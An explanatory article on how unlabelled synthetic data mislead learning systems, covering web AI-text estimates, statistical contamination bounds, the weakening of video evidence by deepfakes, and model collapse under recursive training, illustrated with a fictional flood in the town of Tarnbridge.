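# How machine-learning systems fail when unlabelled synthetic data pass for real and spread widely

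## What does it mean for a learning system to lose touch with reality?

A machine-learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots, video feeds, search engines and driver-assistance cameras depend on such systems. Until a few years ago, nearly all of their examples, such as articles, photographs and gauge readings, came from people and instruments. A growing share now comes from other programs.

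Synthetic data are text, images, video, records or user behaviour that someone has fabricated or generated with a model or simulation, rather than recorded from the world. Engineers often train models on data they have synthesised on purpose, with good results, because they know which files are synthetic. Problems arise when synthetic data lose their labels, spread in many copies and enter a learning system as if they were records of real events. In controlled experiments, researchers have made models break down completely by training each generation on the output of earlier ones. It is much less certain how far synthetic data have degraded systems in public use.

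### How a model learns

Training sets a model's parameters, the many adjustable numbers it contains. To train a language model, a program feeds it the opening of a passage from a large collection of text, the corpus, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The program compares these probabilities with the word that actually comes next, then shifts each parameter slightly to make that word more probable. After many repetitions, the model's probabilities come close to the distribution of the corpus, meaning how often each kind of item occurs in it. Image classifiers and recommenders learn in much the same way, but an image classifier predicts a label and a recommender predicts a click.

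In symbols, training looks for parameters θ that make this average small:

(1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is the input of the i-th example, yᵢ is the answer that goes with it, f is the model, and the loss is a number that grows as the model's output departs from yᵢ. The expression contains examples and parameters and nothing else. A report of a real flood moves the parameters, and a report of a flood that never happened moves them by the same arithmetic. What separates the two is provenance, the record of where an item came from, how it was made and how it was altered. Provenance usually sits outside the item, in a caption or a file header, and copying often strips it off.

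Extra data from a camera or a web search help a system only if they have their own link to the world. In Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Dan Klein, a professor at UC Berkeley, describes this dependence as a problem of supply. He argues that today's models are capable because of what people put online without using models, and he asks what later models would learn from if people stopped producing knowledge independently of them.

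### A definition that can fail a test

A learning system loses touch with reality when its outputs continue to fit the data it received but increasingly disagree with independently checked facts. Testing for this requires comparing the outputs with more data from the same source and also with reference data that someone has checked against the world without relying on that source.

Suppose emergency planners in the fictional riverside town of Tarnbridge commission a realistic video and a map for a flood drill. The video shows brown water pouring down Mill Street, and the map shades every street by depth, with a metre and a half on Mill Street. Both are captioned "Planning exercise, no real event." A resident reposts them without the caption, and within a day thousands of copies circulate. The river never leaves its banks, and the town gauge shows a normal level all week.

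The video and the map are synthetic projections, which show what might happen or might have happened. The map may be an excellent projection, with every depth right for a flood of that size. The same image is wrong only when it is used as a record of that week.

Suppose engineers train a model on local posts, once before the video spreads and once after, and each time ask it 100 questions about which Tarnbridge streets have flooded. Both times, 96 of its answers agree with other posts from the same collection. But the number that agree with the gauge and the council's inspection log falls from 95 before the video spreads to 78 after. Engineers commonly test a model on items held back from its own collection. In Tarnbridge those items would include the reposts, so the test would not detect this drop.

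The definition does not specify a cause. A model also becomes less accurate when the world changes after its training ends. To show that synthetic data caused a rise in error, an experimenter needs a second model, trained in the same way on the same material without the synthetic items, and has to score both models against the same reference data. Researchers can do this in a laboratory, but outsiders who study a commercial system seldom have its training data, let alone a second model, so claims about deployed systems usually rest on weaker evidence.

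### Four routes into a system

The Tarnbridge video can affect a language model through its training corpus. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the public web as the largest source of text for training language models. Developers take much of that text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies billions of pages at a time. If the crawler copies pages that describe the flood as fact, a model trained on them months later will give a high probability to sentences in which Mill Street flooded. It will keep doing so until someone retrains or corrects it.

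Synthetic data can also affect a model through logs of user behaviour. A video feed records who watched a fabricated clip to the end and who shared it, and its ranking model trains on that record. The log may be accurate, since people did watch, but it is a mistake to treat their attention as a sign that the clip was worth showing as news. Fabricators can also produce the behaviour itself, using automated accounts that click and watch.

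Synthetic images and video can mislead a system even if it never trains on them. For example, a traffic-control program might scan public video for standing water and close flooded roads. If it receives a synthetic clip of water on Mill Street when the real street is dry, it will report a flood there, even though it has classified the pixels correctly and its parameters haven't changed.

The fourth route is through the documents a system looks up when it answers a question. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents and then writes an answer from them. If a resident asks whether Mill Street is passable and the chatbot fetches reposts of false synthetic content, a faithful summary of them will be false, even if the training corpus was clean.

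When a model trains on synthetic data from corpora or behaviour logs, its parameters change, so the error remains after the post that caused it is gone. Camera input and retrieved documents affect only the current answer, so the next answer can be right once the clip or document is gone. But if someone publishes the wrong answer, a crawler can collect it for the next training corpus.

### How much synthetic text is online

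Researchers have counted text on web pages far more thoroughly than anything else, and their figures for it run from 10% to 50%.

The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, used the simplest design. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a detector, or classifier that estimates from content alone whether an item is synthetic. It scores each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and they counted every page that scored 0.2 or above. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages reached that threshold. Among pages published after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 35% did.

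The lower figure includes many pages too old for a chatbot to have written. The higher figure is based on fewer pages, because only 10% to 15% have a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset of the web.

For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled only new pages, those that the Internet Archive, a digital library, had first saved in each of 33 months from August 2022 to May 2025. They ran the longest paragraph of each English page through a commercial detector. By mid-2025, the detector classed about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

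The highest figure comes from Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies gain search traffic. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, its researchers drew 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl, ran three commercial detectors on each and averaged the results. Primarily AI-generated pieces made up 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026, with almost no change over the last five quarters.

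Visokay and colleagues ran the largest count, on 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls. They tried to correct for the detectors' mistakes, using pages from before 2022 to estimate false alarms and labelled test collections to estimate misses. They estimated that about 24% of all pages in August 2026, and 32.8% of English pages, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text.

| Count | Pages in the denominator | What counts as AI | Latest share |
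| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages in the crawl | Score of 0.2 or more | 10% (July 2026) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those with a date after ChatGPT's release | Score of 0.2 or more | 35% (July 2026) |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive | AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% (mid-2025) |
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles | Most of the text | 49.9% (early 2026) |
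| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of main text | Any AI generation or editing, corrected for error | About 24% (August 2026) |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the variation between estimates comes from which pages they cover. The synthetic share of new pages will be higher than that of all pages as long as old human-written pages stay online. Articles and listicles are also easy to produce in bulk, so a sample confined to them should show a higher synthetic share than one that includes court notices and club newsletters.

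The same difference partly explains why Graphite found a plateau while Visokay and colleagues found growth speeding up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 since then. If the synthetic share of new articles held steady at half, the share among all pages would still rise, but that alone would not make the rise accelerate. However, about four-fifths of the increase that Visokay and colleagues measured came from the least-linked sites, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, and a sample of articles may miss much of it.

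The 10% and 32.8% figures both describe English pages in the same archive, a month apart, so different denominators do not explain the gap. Visokay and colleagues point out that a raw count of flagged pages reflects the detector's errors. For missed pages alone to explain the gap, though, Open Pangram would have had to miss about seven in ten AI-written pages in the Pew sample (assuming the 1% false-alarm rate that its earliest crawls suggest). On one standard English test collection, it missed fewer than three in ten at the setting that Visokay and colleagues used.

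Other choices must matter too. Visokay and colleagues dropped very short pages and scored only the main text. They also used a more sensitive detector setting, which flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% in the Pew sample. Their correction also has a weak point. In their fitted model, the second of their two detectors is little better than chance on web pages, so the estimate relies heavily on the first. Together, the two studies support an estimate no more precise than a tenth to a third of English pages for the summer of 2026. Even the top of that range is far below the 90% of online content forecast for 2026 in a 2022 Europol report, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*.

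All of these are estimates of a contamination share, the fraction of a body of data that is synthetic. How much synthetic material people and programs encounter depends on the exposure share, the fraction of what a ranking system shows or retrieves that is synthetic. This share appears to be lower in the evidence so far. Axios reported on a companion study by the same marketing agency, which found that AI-generated articles made up 14% of the articles ranking in Google Search and 18% of those cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity. The agency estimated that about half of new articles were AI-generated at the time.

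### Machine-written and false are different things

A detector estimates who or what wrote a text, but does not check its claims. Several of these counts would include a correct list of opening hours that a shopkeeper had asked a chatbot to tidy up, while a lie that someone typed by hand would add no AI text to the web.

Dolezal and colleagues tested directly whether false claims become more common as AI text spreads. A language model extracted up to five checkable claims from each sampled page, and 50 paid annotators searched for evidence on them. Months with more AI text did not have a higher share of refuted claims; the correlation was slightly negative and not statistically significant (ρ = −0.19, p = 0.27). In their survey of American adults, however, 75.1% agreed that they were encountering more false information as AI content spread. The three shares printed for that question add up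 to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong.

The null result is weaker than it looks. Each annotator handled five articles, for a total of at most 250 across 33 months, or seven or eight a month, and samples that small could easily miss a modest rise in error. The test also compared months, not AI pages with human ones. It counted a claim as false only when an annotator found evidence against it, so a false claim such as "Mill Street flooded on Tuesday" might well have been recorded as "not enough evidence".

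Synthetic text can also shift the distribution of training data even when every sentence in it is true. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated or AI-assisted pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and that their average positive-sentiment score was about twice as high. A model trained on such pages could reproduce every date correctly but misrepresent how varied human opinion is or how often people complain.

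None of the four counts covers images, video, click logs or sensor readings. Visokay and colleagues also exclude anything behind a login or inside an app, which leaves out most of the large social platforms. None of the counts would include the Tarnbridge clip, which was posted to one of those platforms with a one-line comment.

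## Why do fabricated data do harm if they look statistically real?

On the face of it, a good enough forgery should do a learner no harm at all. Training fits a model to the distribution of its examples, and where they came from does not enter the calculation. Write P for the distribution of genuine flood reports and G for the distribution of fabricated ones. If a fraction ε of the collection is fabricated (the contamination share), the learner draws its examples from

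(1 − ε)P + εG

When G equals P, this expression equals P for any value of ε, so a model trained on the mixture should be much like one trained only on genuine reports.

The algebra is right, but G = P is a much stricter condition than looking real. Even when it holds, fewer answers remain correct than one might expect.

### What "indistinguishable" can mean

People who call synthetic data indistinguishable from real data may mean that no detector can tell a synthetic item from a real one, or that the two datasets have the same distribution. Or they may be assuming, without saying so, that the events each item depicts caused that item, as water on Mill Street causes a camera there to record water.

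Suppose Tarnbridge council collects reports through a web form with boxes for the street, the date, and "flooded" or "dry". Someone who has never been to the town can submit an entry identical to one a resident might have sent, so no detector can identify a fabricated entry by its content. But if residents tick "flooded" in 22% of their entries and the fabricator ticks it every time, the two distributions are far apart.

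A statistician could use that gap to some extent by treating "flooded" entries as more suspect, although the size of the gap limits how well any detector can do. To weigh the entries properly, she would need to know how often residents truthfully tick "flooded", which is what the council set up the form to find out.

Now suppose the fabricator takes more care and ticks "flooded" exactly as often as residents do, for the right streets and in the right seasons, but picks the days at random. G now equals P, so a model can learn how often Mill Street floods as accurately as it would from real entries. But the fabricated entry for last Tuesday does not help it answer a question about that day, because the entry has no connection with what the river did. Matching the real distribution is therefore enough for questions about frequencies, but a question about a single event needs records that the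 event caused.

The objection therefore holds only if the fake data have the same distribution as the real data, and most fakes only resemble real examples individually. People who fake floods usually want attention, so they have little reason to fake dry streets. A generative model comes closer to the real distribution because it learned from real examples, but it has seen only a sample of them. When models are trained on earlier models' output over several generations, rare cases tend to disappear. Dolezal and colleagues found extra similarity among AI pages, which is a sign of this mismatch on the web.

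### Synthetic reports add no information of their own

A fabricator can match P exactly only by already knowing it, and the fabricated reports can then pass on only that knowledge. Information theory makes this precise with mutual information, I(X; D), which is the amount by which learning D reduces uncertainty about X, usually measured in bits. It is zero when D is independent of X.

Let X be the facts about which Tarnbridge streets flood, let D be the genuine reports, and let Z be anything that a computer produces from D, such as a trained model or a batch of synthetic reports that the model writes. If Z depends on the facts only through D, the data-processing inequality holds:

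I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to synthetic training data and give a short proof. It counts the information that D and Z jointly carry about X in two ways:

I(X; D, Z) = I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already has". The computer made Z from D alone, so Z adds nothing for someone who already has D, and I(X; Z | D) is zero. Therefore I(X; Z) = I(X; D) − I(X; D | Z). The subtracted term cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; D). It also follows that I(X; D, Z) = I(X; D), so a learner with both the genuine reports and the synthetic batch has no more information about the streets than it had with the genuine reports alone. Randomness in the generator does not change this, because a random number has no link to Mill Street.

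Synthetic reports do harm when someone counts them as new observations. Suppose engineers have 100 genuine reports, of which 30 are marked "flooded". Their estimate of the flooding rate is 30%, with a standard error (the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth) of about 4.6 percentage points. They fit a simple model and generate 900 more reports at the same rate, but the labels identifying these as synthetic get lost. A colleague who finds the 1,000 reports will calculate a standard error of 1.4 points. But if the flooding rate in the original 100 was too high by chance, the rate in the other 900 will probably be too high as well. The actual standard error of the pooled estimate is about 4.8 points, slightly worse than with the genuine reports alone.

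*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves the corresponding result for statistical estimation, using Fisher information, which measures how precisely an unknown quantity can be estimated from a sample. A synthetic sample never has more Fisher information than the sample it was generated from. According to the paper, users who do not know the size of the original sample have no guarantee that the synthetic one contains much information. The colleague with 1,000 unlabelled reports is in this position, because the file does not show that they were generated from only 100 observations.

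All this may seem to prove too much, because developers do improve models with synthetic data. Li and colleagues explain these successes by an outside signal, S, such as a proof checker that rejects invalid proofs or a set of tests that a generated program must pass. The limit on what the model can know about X then rises to

I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

where the added term is whatever the signal contributes beyond the original data. If a council inspector throws out every generated report that contradicts the inspection log, the reports that remain do carry new information, and all of it comes from the inspector. A generator that learned from records the learner has never seen can also bring in something new.

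Li and colleagues describe a case from their own work in which no such signal was present. They repeatedly trained a judge model, which decides whether answers meet a set of requirements, on its own earlier verdicts. The model became stricter each time until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers stayed the same. They give no figures, so the case is more an illustration of the argument than evidence for it.

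### How far unknown fakes can move the answer

Usually nobody knows what G is. Statisticians have a standard model for this situation, in which each item comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from G with probability ε, the items are unlabelled, and G can be any distribution. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) credits the model to Peter Huber.

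Suppose 30% of the reports in a very large collection say "flooded", and the council knows that 10% of the reports are fabricated but not which ones. In a typical hundred reports, if all ten fabricated ones say "flooded", then 20 of the 90 genuine ones do, a true rate of 22.2%. If all ten say "dry", then 30 of the 90 genuine ones say "flooded", a true rate of 33.3%. A mix of the two can give any rate in between. The council sees 30% "flooded" in every case, however many reports it collects.

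Manski and Molinari (2008), in *Skip sequencing*, a paper about wrong answers in questionnaires, give the general formula for a yes-or-no item. If a fraction q of the records say yes, the true fraction lies between

(q − ε)/(1 − ε) and q/(1 − ε)

with the ends cut off at 0 and 1 where necessary. The distance between the two ends is ε/(1 − ε), or 11.1 percentage points when ε is 10%.

The same limit applies to data of any kind, including text and images. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. For a yes-or-no report, it is the difference between the two rates of "yes". Chen and colleagues explain that two candidate truths cannot be told apart if their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε).

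To see why, take two candidates, P₁ and P₂, and look for fabrications G₁ and G₂ that would make the observed mixtures identical:

(1 − ε)P₁ + εG₁ = (1 − ε)P₂ + εG₂

To make the two mixtures identical, G₁ must add probability wherever P₁ gives an outcome less than P₂ does, and G₂ must add it wherever P₂ gives less. The total shortfall on each side is (1 − ε) · TV, where TV is the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂, because genuine items make up only 1 − ε of each mixture. Fabricated items can supply at most ε, so they can cover the shortfall whenever (1 − ε) · TV ≤ ε, or equivalently TV ≤ ε/(1 − ε). Any fabricated items left over can follow the same distribution in both mixtures. Once the mixtures are identical, no procedure can tell P₁ from P₂, however large the sample or the model.

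Collecting more data does not remove the error that fabricated data introduce. Chen and colleagues prove that when estimating the average of normally distributed (bell-shaped) data with p dimensions, the best achievable squared error is of the order of the larger of p/n and ε², where n is the number of observations and ε is the fraction that are fabricated. With one dimension and 10,000 observations, the two terms are equal when ε is 1%. Leaving constants aside, if more than about 1% of the data are fabricated, adding observations beyond 10,000 hardly reduces the error.

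The range from 22.2% to 33.3% also depends on the generous assumption that the genuine reports are still a fair sample of what happened. That assumption fails if fabricated reports replace particular genuine ones. If someone who wanted to protect house prices changed "flooded" to "dry" in a tenth of all the council's records, the true rate would have been 40%. Changing the same number from "dry" to "flooded" would mean a true rate of 20%. Manski and Molinari show that without the assumption the range is q ± ε, here 20% to 40%.

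Either range requires an upper limit on ε, which cannot be determined from the reports alone. If up to a third of the reports could be fabricated, the first formula gives a true rate anywhere from 0 to 45%. The web counts do not provide a limit either, because they do not measure how many reports are false.

These worst-case limits give the range of truths that the data cannot exclude, and an actual batch of fakes may do much less damage or none. The limits also depend on G being unknown. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the fakes come from the learner's own earlier models. In each round, every example has a fixed chance of carrying a label from the previous model instead of the true label, and the learner cannot tell which it has received. The usual method, choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on all the data so far, can stop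 improving once more than half of the new labels are synthetic. The paper also gives algorithms whose error keeps falling towards zero even when most labels are synthetic, though they are designed without regard to computing time.

This is possible because the learner still has its old models. In this setup, a label that contradicts the previous model's answer must be true. A council that receives fabricated reports from strangers cannot check them this way.

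### What one clip is worth

Besides distorting a rate, fabricated data change how strongly a single piece of evidence supports a conclusion, even for a system whose parameters they don't change.

Consider again the traffic-control program that scans public video for floods on Mill Street. On any given day, before it sees any video, the chance of a flood is 1%. If there is a flood, the chance that a clip of it turns up is 0.9. Suppose that on a dry day the chance of a realistic but false clip is 0.001, because faking one takes a film crew. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a flood on a day when a clip appears:

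(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.90

Out of 10,000 days, 100 have floods, and clips appear on 90 of them. False clips appear on about 10 of the 9,900 dry days. So roughly 90 of the 100 days with a clip are days with a flood.

If anyone with a phone can make a convincing clip in a minute, and the chance of a false clip on a dry day rises to 0.3, false clips will appear on 2,970 dry days. There are still 90 clips of real floods, so the probability of a flood, given a clip, is 90 out of 3,060, or about 3%.

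The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The ratio has dropped from 900 to 3. If clips were as likely on dry days as on flood days, it would be 1, and a clip would not change the odds of a flood.

| Chance of a false clip on a dry day | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a flood, given a clip |
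| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 900 | 90% |
| 0.9% | 100 | 50% |
| 3% | 30 | 23% |
| 30% | 3 | 3% |

A program that still uses the old rate it learned will output a 90% chance of a flood on days when the true figure is 3%. Even if its image recognition is perfect, its estimate of how often such clips appear without a flood is out of date.

Genuine footage also becomes weaker evidence, by the same arithmetic. If the river does flood and a resident films it, a program using the correct new rate should raise its estimate of the chance of a flood only from 1% to 3%, because it can't tell her clip from the others. *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Fallis, 2020) makes this argument about deepfakes, which are realistic videos made with machine learning that typically show people doing things they never did. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) retells Fallis's analogy with snakes. Where harmless king snakes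 have bands similar to a coral snake's, the bands are a weaker sign that a snake is venomous.

Harris argues that genuine footage is weakened by the likelihood that fakes exist. Fakes don't have to exist for this to happen, but the mere possibility of making them isn't enough. This fits the calculation, where 0.3 is the probability of a false clip on a dry day, so the resident's clip is weaker evidence even in a week when nobody has faked anything.

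He also points out that fakes undermine trust in recordings of some subjects more than others. A video of a politician using a slur is more suspect than one of the same politician saying a platitude, though both are equally easy to fake. In Tarnbridge, a clip of a dry Mill Street would keep most of its value, since few people have a reason to forge one.

Not everyone accepts that the loss is serious. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) accepts that deepfakes may increase false positives but argues from a different account of animal signalling that the threat might still be negligible. The arithmetic supports this for small increases. If the chance of a false clip doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the probability of a flood would fall only from 90% to 82%. In this example, the probability falls below 50% when the chance of a false clip passes about 0.9%. The 0.3 used here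 is invented, and measurement would be needed to show whether real footage of any kind has reached such a point.

Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* that deepfakes are much less worrying once one considers the social norms around recordings, and that manipulated photographs set important precedents. If such norms make a known local reporter far less likely than a stranger to post a false clip, her footage has a much higher likelihood ratio than a stranger's. This is a good defence for viewers who know where a clip came from, but it doesn't help a program that receives the clip after a repost has removed the name.

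### Five reposts of one clip

When a clip goes viral, a program can also mistake copies for confirmation. Suppose the program has learned the new rate and correctly gives a clip a likelihood ratio of 3. It finds only five reposts of the clip, not the original upload, and treats them as five independent pieces of evidence. It therefore multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 3 five times, which gives odds of 243 to 99, and reports a 71% chance of a flood. The correct probability is still about 3%, because all five reposts are the same clip.

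Someone in another town shares the clip without looking at the river, so once the program has the clip, that repost adds no evidence and has a likelihood ratio of 1. This follows from the equation in the data-processing argument, I(X; D, Z) = I(X; D), where D is the clip and Z is its reposts. A repost would count for more if sharing depended on the facts. For example, a repost by someone who lives on Mill Street and has just looked out of the window is partly a new observation.

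Clips can also fail to be independent when none is a copy of another. Five generated clips that show the street from five different windows share no footage, so a search for duplicates would not flag them. But if one person made them all in one evening, they are not five independent pieces of evidence. Their joint likelihood ratio depends on how often somebody fakes a set of five on a dry day, and it may be far from 243.

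Copies have the same effect in training. Training minimises an average loss with one term for each item in the collection, so a report that appears a hundred times affects the parameters a hundred times in each pass through the data. Copying also raises the contamination share. One fabricated report among 900 genuine ones makes ε about 0.1%, which leaves the true flood rate uncertain by about a tenth of a percentage point. If people repost that report until the collection holds a hundred copies, ε rises to 10%, and an engineer who knows only that share again faces an uncertainty of 11 points.

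## What happens to models trained repeatedly on real and synthetic data?

The Tarnbridge engineers mistook 900 generated reports for genuine ones only once. Suppose they now train a model on the pooled file, have it write more reports, train another model on those, and so on. Each round is a generation. Every model can learn its predecessor's errors as facts and add some of its own. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse, though they disagree about how severe it must be to count.

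The outcome depends largely on what engineers do with the old data. They can discard the old data at each generation and train only on the latest model's output, which is called replacement, or keep the old data and add the new output, which is called accumulation. In experiments, models generally collapse under replacement but usually get only a little worse under accumulation.

### The first experiments

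Two research groups brought the idea to wide attention with preprints in 2023. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published a version of theirs in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They distinguish two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model begins to lose the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

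They fine-tuned, or further trained, OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block. These predictions became the next model's training text. They scored each generation by its perplexity on real articles. Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, which means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

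When the group kept none of the original text, later generations of the model got worse. The paper, which made model collapse famous, gives the decline as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or by 20 to 28 points. When the group mixed in a random tenth of the original text at each generation, the decline was minor.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained image generators from scratch at each generation. They first trained one, StyleGAN2, on 70,000 photographs of faces. When they trained each later generation only on synthetic images, faint cross-hatching in the generated faces grew more pronounced each time. A second generator, trained on handwritten digits, produced illegible ones by the tenth generation. Keeping all the real photographs in the training data slowed the face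 generator's decline but did not stop it over the six generations plotted. In the experiments with digits, adding enough new real images at each generation did stop the decline.

Many developers set a generator to favour typical, good-looking images over unusual ones. In the experiments, this setting preserved image quality through the training loop, but diversity fell faster than without it.

### Where the errors come from

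Shumailov and colleagues trace the decline to three kinds of error. The main one arises because each generation learns from a finite sample, which makes its estimates slightly off and can leave out rare items by chance. Larger samples reduce this error.

A model may also be too simple for its data. If flood depths in Tarnbridge cluster around ankle height and waist height, a single bell curve fitted to them will give the highest probability to depths around the knee, which hardly ever occur, and more readings will not correct this. On its own, though, this error happens only once, because the next bell curve, fitted to data generated by the first, can match it perfectly.

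Finally, training is imperfect. The procedure that adjusts the parameters may favour some solutions over others, even when the data are unlimited and the model is flexible enough to fit them.

### The arithmetic of keeping old data

Replacing earlier data with synthetic data gives different results from adding synthetic data to it, even when finite sampling is the only source of error. Suppose engineers want to estimate the average depth of water on Mill Street during a flood. Depths follow a bell curve around the true average μ with a known variance σ², and the engineers start with n real readings. The first model's estimate of the average, μ̂₁, has an error variance (the average squared distance from the truth) of σ²/n. The model then generates n synthetic readings around μ̂₁, a second model estimates their average, and so on.

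Under replacement, the model at generation t sees only readings centred on its predecessor's estimate. It inherits that estimate and adds a sampling error of its own, eₜ:

μ̂ₜ = μ̂ₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Each error has a variance of σ²/n and does not depend on the earlier ones, so the variances add up. After t generations the error variance is

tσ²/n

which grows without limit.

Under accumulation, the file at generation t holds t batches of n readings. The t − 1 older batches average exactly μ̂ₜ₋₁, because that is how the previous model got its estimate. The new batch averages μ̂ₜ₋₁ + eₜ, but it makes up only 1/t of the file. Therefore

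μ̂ₜ = μ̂ₜ₋₁ + eₜ/t

Dividing an error by t divides its variance by t², so after t generations the error variance is

(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however long it gets. With 100 readings per generation, the error variance after 50 generations is 0.50σ² under replacement and about 0.016σ² under accumulation. If depths typically vary by 20 centimetres, the estimate will typically be off by about 14 centimetres under replacement and about 2.5 under accumulation.

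*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proved the same contrast for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. It extended an earlier proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that error grows in proportion to t when new synthetic data replace the earlier data.

The comparison favours accumulation in one respect, since the file also gets bigger. Suppose that the engineers discard the old data but have the latest model generate t times as many readings at generation t, to match the size of the accumulated file. The sum then becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, which grows slowly but has no upper limit. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having more readings, but at this rate of growth only keeping the old ones puts a ceiling on the error. (If the synthetic batch doubled at every generation, the sum would stay below 2 even under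 replacement.)

| How the engineers retrain | Error variance at generation 50, n = 100 | Is there a ceiling? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement, 100 readings each time | 0.50σ² | No |
| Replacement, with 100 more readings each time | 0.045σ² | No |
| Accumulation | 0.016σ² | Yes |
| No retraining, only the original 100 readings | 0.010σ² | Yes |

By generation 50, 98% of the accumulated file is synthetic. A far smaller share of fabricated reports did more damage to the council's flood rate, because those reports could have any distribution, while the synthetic readings come from a model fitted to the real ones. The synthetic readings still add no information, so even accumulating data gives worse results than using the original 100 readings alone.

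Fresh readings also stop the drift. Suppose that the engineers replace the file at each generation, but a share p of the new file consists of new real readings. Each model then inherits only 1 − p of its predecessor's error, and the error variance settles at

(σ²/n) / (1 − (1 − p)²)

however good or bad the first model was. With p at 10%, this is about 0.053σ². At 1%, it is 0.50σ², as bad as 50 generations without any real data. This may be why *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) can describe small fixed proportions of real data as insufficient to stop collapse, and also say that enough human data can prevent it.

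### Shrinking variance and vanishing rare cases

Real generators have to estimate the variance of the data as well as the average. Under replacement, each generation multiplies the previous variance by a random factor. This factor averages 1, so the average variance across many runs does not change. But in nearly any single run the variance eventually shrinks, because a 20% fall followed by a 20% rise leaves 96% of the starting value.

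With 100 readings per generation, the median run has about 60% of the original variance after 50 generations and less than 1% after 500. With ten readings, the median run's variance is below 1% of the original after 50 generations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1, as do Alemohammad and colleagues. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should judge collapse by single runs, because a developer of large language models follows one sequence of models and cannot afford to train many and average over them.

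Under accumulation, the variance barely moves. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, derive the exact limit for a one-dimensional bell curve. The average variance tends towards

σ² · sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

which is about 98.4% of the original for n = 100.

Rare cases can disappear long before the overall variance does. Suppose that one of 100 Tarnbridge reports mentions a flood on Chapel Lane after a blocked drain. A model that learns the frequencies perfectly will give such a report a probability of 1%, and the chance that none appears among its next 100 reports is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If none does, the next model will give such reports a probability of zero, and under replacement they can never return. The chance that they have disappeared by the tenth generation is about 84%.

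An item that appears only once is no more likely to be kept in a bigger file. A report that appears once in a file of a million also has a 37% chance of being absent from the next million. Under accumulation, the original report stays in the file, but a flood that none of the first 100 reports mentioned won't turn up later.

If replacement continues for long enough, every report will be the same. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, point out that for N equally common kinds of item and D samples per generation, the expected number of generations this takes is proportional to D log N. With a million samples and a thousand kinds, that is on the order of seven million generations. If one takes this simple model at face value, they say, total collapse poses virtually no present threat. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of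 Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, also find that forgetting is slow in simple distributions when samples are large. Both results are consistent with the early loss of Chapel Lane, since a model can lose thousands of rare facts long before it can produce only a single sentence.

### Tests of accumulation

Shumailov and colleagues prove their theorems only for replacement. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed a misprint in the line that states this assumption. Critics reply that the assumption does not fit the web, because people do not delete all existing pages each time a company releases a model.

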